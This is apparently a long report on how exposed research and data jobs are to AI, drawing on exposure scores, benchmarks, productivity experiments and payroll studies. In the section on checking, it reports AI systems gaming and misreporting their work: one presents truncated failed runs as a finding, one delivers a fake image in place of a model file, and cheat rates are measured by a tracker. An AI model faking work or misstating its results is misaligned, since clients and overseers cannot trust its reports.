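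More recent evidence suggests that the 33 percent figure understates what AI can do today. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. The users' estimates were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations but lower than the theoretical exposure. Almost six in ten expected the share to be higher in a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

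Computer and mathematical jobs were overrepresented, making up about 30 percent of the sample compared with 4 percent of US employment, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. People who use AI a lot may overrate it, but they also know more about what it can do. Workers with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. Many said that AI lacked the judgement and knowledge of context that their work required. If they are right, beginners' jobs are more exposed than senior ones in the same occupation, and a single score for the whole occupation can't show that difference.

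The newest figures on research are from November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on an analysis of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of research sessions with Claude, although Anthropic estimates that it takes up only 27.6 percent of researchers' time. In Claude Code, the company's tool for programming and other long tasks, the share was 48.1 percent. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance for results. So researchers use AI most for the work that many data analysts and research assistants do all day, and less for the work scientists consider most important.

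### How much of the use is automation

In November 2025, 52 percent of Claude conversations were augmentation and 45 percent were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Automation had been more common in some earlier periods. But Anthropic reported in January 2026 that automation dominates when companies connect their own software to Claude.

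This difference matters for data entry. A clerk can ask a chatbot about an unclear invoice, but a company may not need the clerk if software reads every invoice and enters the figures into its accounts without any conversation.

Anthropic classifies a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. It also counts feedback loops as automation, in which the user keeps asking for changes, such as making an email less formal. These categories describe only what happens in the conversation. If an analyst has Claude write a program with a single request and then spends an hour testing it, the conversation counts as automation. A long discussion of a statistical problem counts as augmentation, even if the analyst would otherwise have asked a junior colleague and the company later decides it doesn't need that colleague.

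The tool people use also affects how much they delegate. Conversations where users had Claude write a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds, but the typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's other products. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work. Since nearly half of researchers' Claude Code sessions are data analysis, moving from chatbots to tools like Claude Code could raise the automated share of data work even if the models stopped improving.

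Some evidence points the other way. In tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude produced more text per turn, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns as in tasks from the worst-paid occupations. Anthropic sees the extra turns as a sign of augmentation. They could also mean that difficult tasks take more attempts, and the number of turns may fall as models improve.

### The official categories

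In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five of these sources to rate the AI exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. Three are the theoretical measures by Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two are the Microsoft and Anthropic measures of AI use.

BLS first replaced each score with a percentile, the share of occupations that scored lower on the same measure. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical percentiles and the median of the two usage percentiles. Finally, an algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians. Where a source did not cover an occupation, BLS estimated the missing percentile from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. It did this for 211 of the 4,155 percentiles.

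In an invented example, an occupation has theoretical percentiles of 99, 97 and 70. The median is 97, so the low value of 70 has no effect. Its usage percentiles are 99 and 60. With only two values, the median is their midpoint, 79.5, so the low value reduces the result a lot. A job that people often do with Claude but rarely with Copilot, or the other way round, can therefore fall into a lower category than it would on its theoretical scores alone.

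Percentiles also don't show how far apart jobs' scores are. On Anthropic's measure, market research analysts score 18 percentage points higher than computer user support specialists. But they are only five places apart in a list of hundreds of occupations, so their percentiles differ by less than one point.

Market research analysts should be in one of the top two categories. They are at the 99th percentile on the combined theoretical score and fifth on Anthropic's usage measure, so even a middling rank on Microsoft's would put their median usage rank at about the 75th percentile. The theoretical ranks of data scientists, statisticians and economists also suggest one of the top two categories, but their placement depends more on how much people use AI for their tasks.

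If these jobs are in the top category, they share it with much other office work. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the "very high" category contains 206 occupations, a quarter of the total, including web developers and customer service representatives.

### Why the measures disagree

*Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared seven measures of exposure. Plumbers had very low exposure on all seven. The scores varied more for jobs near the top of the exposure rankings, where most research and data jobs are. The scores are therefore good evidence that a statistician is more exposed than a plumber, but a poor guide to whether a statistician is more exposed than an economist.

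The scores disagree partly because they measure different things. A job can score high on Felten and colleagues' measure because it depends on abilities related to AI, yet contain few tasks that a language model could do in half the time. Usage scores also depend on who the customers are. Claude is popular with programmers, who top Anthropic's list at 75 percent. Copilot is built into Microsoft's office software, so its users may bring it different work.

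The ranking of clerical jobs can depend heavily on the measure used. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, notes that several of them rank high on exposure but low on current use. Yet data entry keyers have the third-highest observed exposure on Anthropic's list. Anthropic counts automatic requests from other software, which may help explain this, since a measure based only on conversations would miss much of the automation of data entry.

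The raters' expertise may also have influenced the results. Eloundou and colleagues relied on experts in language models, who presumably know more about writing code and analysing data than about running a laboratory or interviewing strangers. Brookings warns of a related "narrator's bias", in which researchers, journalists and consultants can easily see how AI affects their own jobs, and this may affect how they interpret the evidence on everyone else's.

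### What a high score leaves open

Even a perfect exposure score would leave out most of what decides employment. A task counts as exposed no matter how many employers use AI for it, and the score doesn't measure how much more analysis clients would buy at a lower price. BLS puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its "very high" exposure category, but it expects the number of customer service representatives to fall and the number of web developers to grow.

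All five sources that BLS combined treat a job as a bundle of independent parts, so Gans and Goldfarb's objection to adding up exposed tasks applies to the official categories too.

In the International Labour Organization's 2025 index, which Nordqvist also describes, a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3 percent are in the most exposed category. The organisation expected AI to transform most of these jobs rather than replace them completely. That judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the index, because an occupation could be transformed and still lose a quarter of its jobs. Anthropic's own study found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations.

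## Tests of AI on research and data work

Most exposure scores don't measure how well AI does a task. Researchers test this by giving AI systems real work and having experts judge the results by the standards they apply to people. The best systems of 2026 do very well on clearly described tasks, including research calculations that would take an expert a day. They do much worse when they have to finish a whole project for a client or employer without help.

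### From single tasks to whole projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest tests, covers 44 occupations, including financial analysts but not data scientists, statisticians or market research analysts. Professionals in these occupations turned work they had done in their jobs into test tasks. Each task has a request, often with files such as spreadsheets attached, and the document or other product that the professional made in response. The professionals had 14 years' experience on average, and a typical task takes them about seven hours.

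Other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the AI's on 220 of the 1,320 tasks, without labels showing which was which. A comparison took over an hour. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The experts may sometimes have recognised the AI's work by its style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Judgments of quality were also partly subjective, since two experts agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons.

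Most models lost mainly because they did not follow the instructions fully, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents before handing them in, and gave it better tools, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Better models and instructions can therefore fix many of these failures, and the 47.6 percent figure is more than a year old. Newer results mostly rank models against one another. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on these tasks with a rating of 1890, but that rating doesn't show how often the model would beat a professional.

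A seven-hour task is only part of a project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects. The AI gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver everything the client ordered. The 240 projects cover 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People then compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, judged by what a paying client would accept (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

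In October 2025, the best system automated 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

Better models explain only part of the rise. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) also describes a change in the set-up. A second AI system acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the instructions and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50. Even the larger budget was a quarter of the $600 a client would have paid on average. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but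 if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining ones, its success rate would still have been 14.6 percent.

A client therefore could not have relied on the best AI for five out of six projects. That figure probably understates the risk to data analysts, because data analysis is only one of the 23 fields, and many of the others, such as architecture, animation and 3D modelling, need specialised software and visual judgment. The median project also took a professional 11.5 hours, longer than the average task in OpenAI's test.

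### AI as a new employee at a research institute

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI and keeps public data on them, ran a test closer to research and data jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, including short research articles, interactive data tools, research on data centres and plans for experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

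The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to replacing the staff, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of the results, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

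The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while one of Epoch's designers drew a simple one from the same request.

Hong and colleagues dropped a twelfth task, drawing basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has partly automated this task in its daily work.

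When OpenAI released its next models in November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "professional outputs that match industry standards." *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models on Epoch's tasks, and none met the employee standard.

Eleven tasks from one small employer are weak evidence about a whole occupation, and the people who set the standard were judging models that might replace them. But unlike in most other tests, the models had to find much of what they needed, as employees do.

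A low score can also reflect the test designers' choice of hard tasks. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked difficult tasks from fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including finance, biology and materials science, and the best model scored 12 percent. An employer deciding how many analysts to keep needs to know how well AI does ordinary work, much of which is easier.

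### Research problems with a definite answer

AI does far better on research problems where an expert has already worked out what to calculate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, and physicists from neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

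One of the problems resembles work a research assistant might do for a professor. A published paper contains a calculation about black holes in a universe with five dimensions, and the task is to repeat it for four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them and get the answer from the results. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

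GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without hints when it could search the web and run programs. This cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21, so solving nearly all of the problems still requires one of the best systems. Without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature.

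Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists rechecked them, found mistakes in their own solutions, and concluded that Astra had been right each time. Each model attempted the problems only once, and some specialists had used AI for their own solutions, both of which weaken the test. A second run might change the score by a problem or two but would hardly affect the overall result.

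All the problems were well-defined, meaning someone had already decided what to calculate and the answer was a number or formula that others could check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches this stage only after starting with a theory, finding an interesting question about it, and working out how to turn that question into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier problem that is just as interesting. In their experience, AI is bad at changing direction in this way and tends to propose new problems full of details that physicists find dull. They acknowledge that these are impressions from their own work, and they did not measure them.

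Problems of this kind used to be first projects for graduate students. Chandra and colleagues now think supervisors should set them only as exercises, because AI can produce the result. A senior physicist who chooses the questions may become more productive, while the beginner who used to do the calculation has less to offer. Work in market research is similarly divided between the person who agrees on the question with the client and the junior analyst who produces the tables.

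Progress on longer research work is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific workflows, but the ranking doesn't show how often a laboratory could use the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI was improving quickly at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

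### How fast success rates are rising

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the largest study of AI's performance on ordinary work. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the government database behind most exposure scores, and wrote one or two concrete examples of each. They ran five of 41 language models on each example and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work.

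The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how they thought a manager would see it. Scores of 1 to 3 meant the answer was not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7 meant the manager could use it without changes but it only just met the requirements, which Mertens and colleagues call "minimally sufficient". An 8 matched the work of an average employee, and a 9 was better. Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

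Research and data work was somewhat harder for the models than the average job:

| Job group | Research and data jobs in it | Answers usable without changes | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | Data scientists, statisticians, operations research analysts | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | Market research and financial analysts | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
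| Life, physical and social science | Scientists, economists, survey researchers | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Office and administrative support | Data entry clerks | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |

These averages include weak and old models. To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues looked only at the best models of each period and fitted this equation:

log-odds of success = α + δ × release date + β × log₁₀(task length)

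The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 60 percent means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The number δ measures how much newer models improve, and β measures how much harder long tasks are.

For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.33, a factor of 1.56 in fifteen months. Under the equation, the odds keep growing by that factor every fifteen months. After four more such periods, in the third quarter of 2030, the odds would be 2.33 × 1.56⁴ ≈ 13.7, and the success rate would be 13.7 / 14.7, or about 93 percent.

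Using all their data, Mertens and colleagues project 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task. At the standard of an average employee, the range is 85 to 96 percent. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that an earlier version of the study, with about 17,000 ratings, projected 80 to 95 percent by 2029. The extra year accounts for part of the difference.

#### Why task length matters for layoffs

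The study's title refers to two ways in which AI could improve. In a crashing wave, AI fails at nearly all long tasks until a new model suddenly succeeds at them, which makes dismissals more likely. In a rising tide, it gets a little better at everything each year, so employers have more time to shrink teams by attrition. Mertens told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that his team saw "the water rising around everyone, step by step", meaning that the improvement was gradual.

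In the equation, β measures how much the success rate changes as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at −0.27 across all models, so a task ten times as long lowers a success rate of 60 percent to 53 percent. An earlier study of programming and research tasks by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found −1.08, which would lower the same rate to 34 percent. Mertens and colleagues think the estimates differ because METR's tasks had exact solutions, such as finding a particular bug, while their own had many acceptable answers. Data analysts do both kinds of work, because they write programs that have to run correctly and reports that can take many forms.

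The projection for 2030 may be too high for real jobs, because every prompt contained all the information the task required and answers were limited to 700 words. The models did not have to look for a data file or find out which of two customer databases was correct. The study also covers only tasks on which GPT-4 had judged that AI could save at least 10 percent of the time.

Mertens and colleagues consider the assumed pace an upper bound, because AI companies cannot keep multiplying their computing power as they have. But their data end in 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system's odds of success grew more than sevenfold between October 2025 and July 2026, though its larger budget and the second AI system account for some of that growth. The assumed pace could therefore prove too slow.

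### What people still have to check

Even at a success rate of 93 percent, seven analyses in a hundred are unfit for use, and the employer doesn't know which ones until someone checks. AI's mistakes are often hard to spot because faulty work looks as finished as the rest.

One reason is that models guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, instead of declining to answer. It did so even though only Claude Fable 5.2 got more answers right. Guessing is less of a risk when an analyst gives the model the documents it needs than when a report depends on background facts that nobody looks up.

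Errors of interpretation can take even longer to find. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have had no reason to doubt the report without opening the raw results and seeing the empty answers.

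Some systems also cheat by producing something that appears to meet the requirements without doing the work. 新智元 reports that in a 3D modelling project on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered a fake picture of the finished object, and evaluators could discover this only by opening the model file. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often systems cheat. In early December 2026, across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. An analytics team could probably accept a rate below 1 percent if it checked a sample of the work, but it would have to check everything from a system that cheats half the time.

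Employers would save the most if AI also checked the work, but the results so far are mixed. On the Remote Labor Index, the work improved when a second AI system criticised the first. But when the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI, the AI overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. Judging a project properly requires opening the files in the right software and looking at them as a client would, which the models being tested also had difficulty doing.

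#### How checking reduces the saving

Suppose an analysis takes 40 hours by hand. AI can produce it at negligible cost, and the result is good enough with probability *p*. An analyst spends *c* hours writing the request and checking the result, and does the whole analysis by hand if it is not good enough. On average the analysis then takes

*c* + (1 − *p*) × 40 hours

and the share of labour saved is

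*s* = *p* − *c*/40

So the saving is the success rate minus the share of the original time spent on requests and checks. The last column of the table uses this saving in the simple formula for employment, with an elasticity of demand of 0.5.

| AI's success rate | Hours for request and checking | Average hours per analysis | Labour saved | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 12 | 70% | −45% |
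| 70% | 8 | 20 | 50% | −29% |
| 70% | 16 | 28 | 30% | −16% |
| 93% | 8 | 10.8 | 73% | −48% |
| 93% | 16 | 18.8 | 53% | −31% |

The first row is unrealistic because it assumes that the analyst can tell good work from bad without spending any time on it. Sixteen hours of requests and checks are enough to keep the loss of jobs below a quarter, the working threshold for mass layoffs, when AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, but not when it succeeds 93 percent of the time. At 93 percent, requests and checks take up 8 of the analyst's 10.8 hours in the fourth row, so employers would gain more from faster checking than from a better model.

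The example understates AI's usefulness because an analyst can often repair a faulty analysis faster than they could redo it. It also assumes that the analyst catches every error, which makes AI seem more useful than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues studied a similar arrangement, in which a professional reviews the AI's work, lets it try again and does the task themselves if the results are still poor. They found that this could save time and money with 2025 models.

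### Experiments on people who use AI

Controlled experiments, which assign AI access at random, can measure how much time people save in practice. In the best-known one on data work, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues (2024, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*) gave data science problems to about 480 Boston Consulting Group consultants without a background in that field, and let some of them use a version of ChatGPT that could run code. When the task was to write a program that cleaned and combined data, the consultants with AI reached 86 percent of the average score of the company's own data scientists, 49 percentage points more than the consultants without AI.

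However, when the consultants later answered questions about data science without AI, those who had used it earlier did no better than the others. An employer could therefore let generalists do some of data scientists' work, but would still need someone able to notice when the AI is wrong. The models in the experiment are now several generations old, and current ones would presumably do more of the work, with the generalist contributing less.

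An experiment with software developers had a very different result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

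METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Returning developers now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new participants 4 percent less, though both estimates were so uncertain that there might have been no saving. Many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment, which probably made the measured saving too small. This problem grows as AI becomes more useful, and METR decided to change its method because of it.

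Experienced developers in the first METR experiment misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, so analysts' reports of the hours they save are weak evidence, as are Claude users' estimates of how much of their work AI could do. We can't infer much from either experiment about the size of the saving in late 2026, because all the AI tools tested are out of date.

One study often cited in this debate should not count as evidence. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more new materials. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

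### From doing tasks to replacing a worker

Most tests begin with a clear request, but many analysts first have to work out what is being asked. If a sales director asks why customers are leaving, the analyst has to find out which customers she means, over what period, and whether she wants to change the prices or defend them to the board. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI did worse when they removed some of the background from the tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the tests from OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety and others. They concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for even high scores to show that AI could automate a digital profession from beginning to end.

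This protects some workers more than others. A junior analyst who gets precise instructions from a senior analyst already works under conditions much like those of the tests.

Access to data is the second obstacle. OpenAI's test leaves out tasks that involve personal information, a company's own software or conversations with colleagues, all of which are routine for a data analyst at an insurer or a hospital. Mertens and colleagues add that the cost of adopting AI may be substantial, especially for small firms. But companies pay much of this cost only once. After a company has connected an AI system to its databases and decided who may see what, it can use the same setup for later analyses. Access problems are therefore more likely to delay job losses than to prevent them.

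Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers the newest models almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He adds that most jobs also involve many tasks away from the computer. This describes field scientists and interviewers better than statisticians and data scientists, who spend much more of their time at a screen.

Finally, someone has to answer for the results. If a bank sets aside too little money because of a faulty forecast, its managers and regulators will want to talk to a person who can explain the method and had the authority to reject it. None of the tests measures this, and better models won't remove the need for it by themselves. But one person can answer for a lot of work. If the AI succeeds 93 percent of the time and each request and check takes eight hours, an analyst in the example above completes 3.7 analyses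 in a 40-hour week instead of one. A team of ten would keep all its members only if its clients ordered almost four times as many analyses.

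## Employment records since 2022

If employers were already replacing analysts with AI, there should be signs in payrolls, unemployment claims and job advertisements. The clearest sign so far is that American companies employ fewer people in their early twenties in jobs exposed to AI, because they hire fewer of them. Researchers have found little evidence that layoffs in these jobs have increased, and they disagree about how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

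### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI, so economists have to estimate it. Most sort occupations by exposure score, measure how employment changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and use the less exposed jobs as a guide to what would otherwise have happened to the exposed ones.

Suppose the number of young analysts falls by 5 percent while the number of young electricians rises by 3 percent. The gap of 8 percentage points is the effect of AI only if the two occupations would have grown at the same rate without it. But analysts are more likely than electricians to have a degree, to work from home, and to have an employer that hired too many people during the pandemic. Anything else that hurt graduates or office workers after 2022 would look like an effect of AI, so researchers check whether employment in the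 two groups followed similar trends before 2022 and adjust for other differences between them.

### The ADP payroll study

The most influential comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which Fortune (2026) describes as the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The sample includes each worker's age and occupation, so the study can track groups too small for most household surveys.

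The study divides occupations into five groups by their theoretical exposure to AI. Market research analysts, data scientists, statisticians and economists almost certainly belong to the most exposed group, but so do many programmers and customer service workers, who greatly outnumber them.

| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
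| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment in the most exposed occupations grew, though a little more slowly than average, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there has been no widespread displacement. Among young workers, however, employment in exposed jobs fell 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in other jobs rose 10 percent. This left young workers' employment in exposed jobs 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

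Only 110 of those 210 jobs existed in 2022 and then disappeared. The other 100 were never created, and counting them as losses assumes that exposed jobs would otherwise have grown as fast as jobs in cleaning, care and construction. Some young people who couldn't find exposed jobs may also have taken less exposed ones. The comparison would then count them twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

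By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and 16 percent, but these aren't comparable with the new 19 percent because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. The adjusted estimates still point in the same direction, but the summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) acknowledges that they have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices.

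#### Fewer hires, not more departures

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have had the opposite effect. Hiring fell further in the exposed jobs, so the employment gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer beginners.

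Separations include resignations, so a drop in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to less than 2 percent of all jobs. The shortfall would matter more if it lasted. Consider­ation of a simple case shows how much: an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and everyone starts at 22 and stays until retirement. If employers hired 19 percent fewer beginners each year, the shortage would reach everyone up to age 31 after ten years, and the occupation would have about 4 percent fewer jobs (10/44 × 19 percent). If employers hired no beginners at all, it would lose 23 percent,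 slightly less than the quarter in the working threshold for mass layoffs. Real occupations also gain and lose people in mid-career, so they would shrink faster if employers cut back on experienced recruits too.

#### Where people use AI to automate

A second comparison in the study makes AI a more plausible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Occupations one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between occupations) higher on automation had about 10 percent lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was about 4 percent among those aged 26 to 30 and almost zero among workers over 40. Occupations with more assistive use showed no similar fall among young workers, and had slightly faster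 growth among workers over 40.

Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Exposed young workers also lost the most ground in the states where people use Claude the most, which fits an effect of AI. But the tasks people automate tend to be standardised, and employers may have had other reasons to cut back on beginners who do such work.

### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

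Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, which sells AI systems, think rising interest rates are a better explanation. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they analysed more than 238 million US job advertisements posted between September 2019 and August 2025. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

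They also doubt that companies could have reacted so quickly. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies until that August, and in late 2023 fewer than one in ten large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

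In March 2022, the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in 40 years. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that information, finance and professional services are especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. About 38 percent of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are in these industries, compared with less than 2 percent of workers in the least exposed.

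A general hiring slowdown can also look like a problem specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, whose employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. By the end there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 25 percent, while every older group has stayed the same size because younger colleagues have aged into it. In actual job advertisements, vacancies for junior and senior workers in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as would be expected in a general slowdown.

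#### Evidence from unemployment claims

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found similar timing in unemployment insurance records for 22 broad occupation groups. The researchers estimated each group's risk of unemployment by comparing the number of people claiming benefits with the number employed. Workers in exposed jobs usually have a much lower risk than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters, but the risk in exposed jobs levelled off after ChatGPT's release.

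The change closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In a statistical model that ignored interest rates, exposed jobs appeared to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT came out. When Frank and colleagues changed the model so that interest rates could affect exposed jobs differently from other jobs, the setback was no longer statistically significant.

An analysis of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles covers new graduates, who often can't claim unemployment benefits. Months before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs overall, so their difficulties were not limited to work that AI can do.

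While interest rates were changing in 2022, technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom, and advertisements for software developers had peaked early that year. A tax change also made American firms spread the cost of research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it at once. Frank and colleagues do not try to establish which of these causes mattered most.

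#### The reply: the gap kept growing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline began before ChatGPT, but argue that the end of the boom explains only part of it. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative level has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards.

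Adjusting for interest rates barely changes their result. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After the adjustment, the difference is 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after interest rates began to fall.

Both sides rely on the same earlier research into which workers suffer when interest rates rise. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that workers with easily automated tasks suffer more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its occupation scores and find that AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive to interest rates overall, partly because building work is so sensitive. But the scores are based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office jobs.

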